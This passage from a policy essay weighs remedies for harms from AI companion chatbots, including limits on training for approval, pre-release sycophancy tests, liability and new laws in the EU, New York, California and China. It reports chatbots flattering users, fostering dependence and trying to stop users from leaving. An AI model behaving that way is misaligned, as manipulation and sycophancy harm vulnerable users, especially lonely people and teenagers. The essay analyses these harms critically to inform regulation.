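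A much earlier halt could also have prevented the harm. If MIRI's limits had applied since 2022, OpenAI presumably could not have trained GPT-4o. Its users would have had weaker chatbots, and perhaps fewer of them would have confided in one. But Replika's users had already formed strong attachments to much weaker models, so the limits might have changed which product people depended on more than how many became dependent.

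Supporters of a halt can also point out that OpenAI failed to manage a fault that ordinary users spotted within days, and question whether it can be trusted with faults that are harder to see.

That is a good argument for outside supervision, and OpenAI's record since then hasn't removed the need for it. The argument supports halting training only if hidden faults could also do serious damage before release. Scher and colleagues argue this about superintelligence, but their claim needs separate evidence, because the flattery of April 2025 shows only that a company's checks failed, not how dangerous the next failure will be.

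### Why countries need not act together

For superintelligence, the sixth premise is essential. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere threatens everybody, so a halt has to cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Companion harms are different because one country's rules can protect its own residents. Teenagers in Fresno benefit if California makes chatbots safer for them, even if companies in other countries change nothing. Some users will switch to foreign apps or run an open model at home, and companies may threaten to withdraw their services, as the experts at the December meeting warned. These familiar enforcement problems make a local law less effective but don't defeat its purpose, so governments can try narrower remedies without waiting for a treaty.

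### Changing what companies reward and test

A limit on training for approval or engagement would address the suspected cause most directly. A regulator could forbid companies from using thumbs-up ratings or return visits as a reward signal, or require a correction such as the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose. The rule would also have to cover how companies choose which trained version to release. Otherwise, a company could stop training on ratings and still release the version that people came back to most.

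Such a rule would remove only one of the causes. Models that have only been pre-trained already tend to agree with a user's stated opinion. Ratings also contain useful information, such as whether an answer solved the problem. Anderson and colleagues would rather change the goal than discard the feedback. They suggest using established psychological questionnaires to measure outcomes such as regret days or weeks later, and having the chatbot briefly explain why it disagrees with a user. However, their proposed mode would be optional, and the people who most want flattery are probably the least likely to switch it on.

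Sycophancy tests before release would be easier to enforce, since an outside tester needs access only to the model. The tests would need to use long conversations that developers could not train on. Even a good test has limits, and Li and colleagues warn against judging a system safe for sustained use just because a sample of its answers contained nothing unacceptable. The experts at the December meeting therefore also recommended monitoring after release, with incident reports and regular outside checks.

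Liability doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance what good training looks like. A company that expects to pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to look for it. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after families sued, and OpenAI published its planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. The timing suggests lawsuits helped, though press coverage and regulators were also putting pressure on the companies. But lawsuits take years, causation is hard to prove, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay.

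### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the product and left training alone.

| Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative practices | Applies since February 2025 | No manipulative or exploitative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | A protocol for suicidal users; notices at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human |
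| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A published suicide protocol; disclosure where users might be misled; extra protections for known minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Establish every user's age, or give everyone the protections for minors |

The European ban comes closest to addressing manipulation itself. It covers techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and it can apply even if nobody intended that effect. It separately covers exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

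The rule would still be hard to apply to flattery. It refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and a company could argue that nobody intended a behavior its model learned in training. Loneliness isn't on the list of weaknesses, although a court might treat it as part of someone's social situation. A companion app that keeps a user in the app for another minute and a half probably hasn't caused significant harm, unless a regulator considers the cumulative effect of every evening.

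New York's and California's laws focus on crises and disclosure. California's *SB 243* bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in crisis to a hotline. People injured by a violation can sue, according to Plural Policy (2025).

The first version of the Californian bill went further. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it included provisions against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals and against encouraging them to use the chatbot more. These provisions would have addressed the incentive behind chatbots' attempts to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, but they were removed. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some of its supporters.

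The surviving provisions offer weak protection against the harms described in the lawsuits. Adam Raine allegedly spent an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, so with a notice every three hours he would have seen about one on a typical day, or none if he talked in shorter sessions. He presumably knew he was talking to a program, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment that knowledge did not make people less susceptible to a chatbot's agreement.

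SB 243 also gives minors extra protection only when the company knows they are minors, which gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, closes that gap by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a minor for these purposes (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). It is part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Session limits address dependence more directly than notices do, though a teenager can still switch to another app.

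In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that addressed the causes more directly. Under the draft, companies could not design a service to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. They would have to let users leave on request, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over when a user mentioned suicide. They would also need separate consent before training models on users' conversations. This consent rule is meant to protect privacy, but it would also restrict training on user feedback, although companies could still use the conversations of everyone who agreed. The draft would also require companies to monitor users' emotional states, which would create a sensitive record of the weaknesses a manipulative system could exploit.

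It is too early to know whether any of these laws reduces harm. Companies must start sending California annual reports on 1 July 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that these will include the number of times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. That number could mislead, as could OpenAI's count of referrals in Adam Raine's chats, because it leaves out what the chatbot wrote next. A more useful report would include the chatbot's next messages and whether the person came back the following night.
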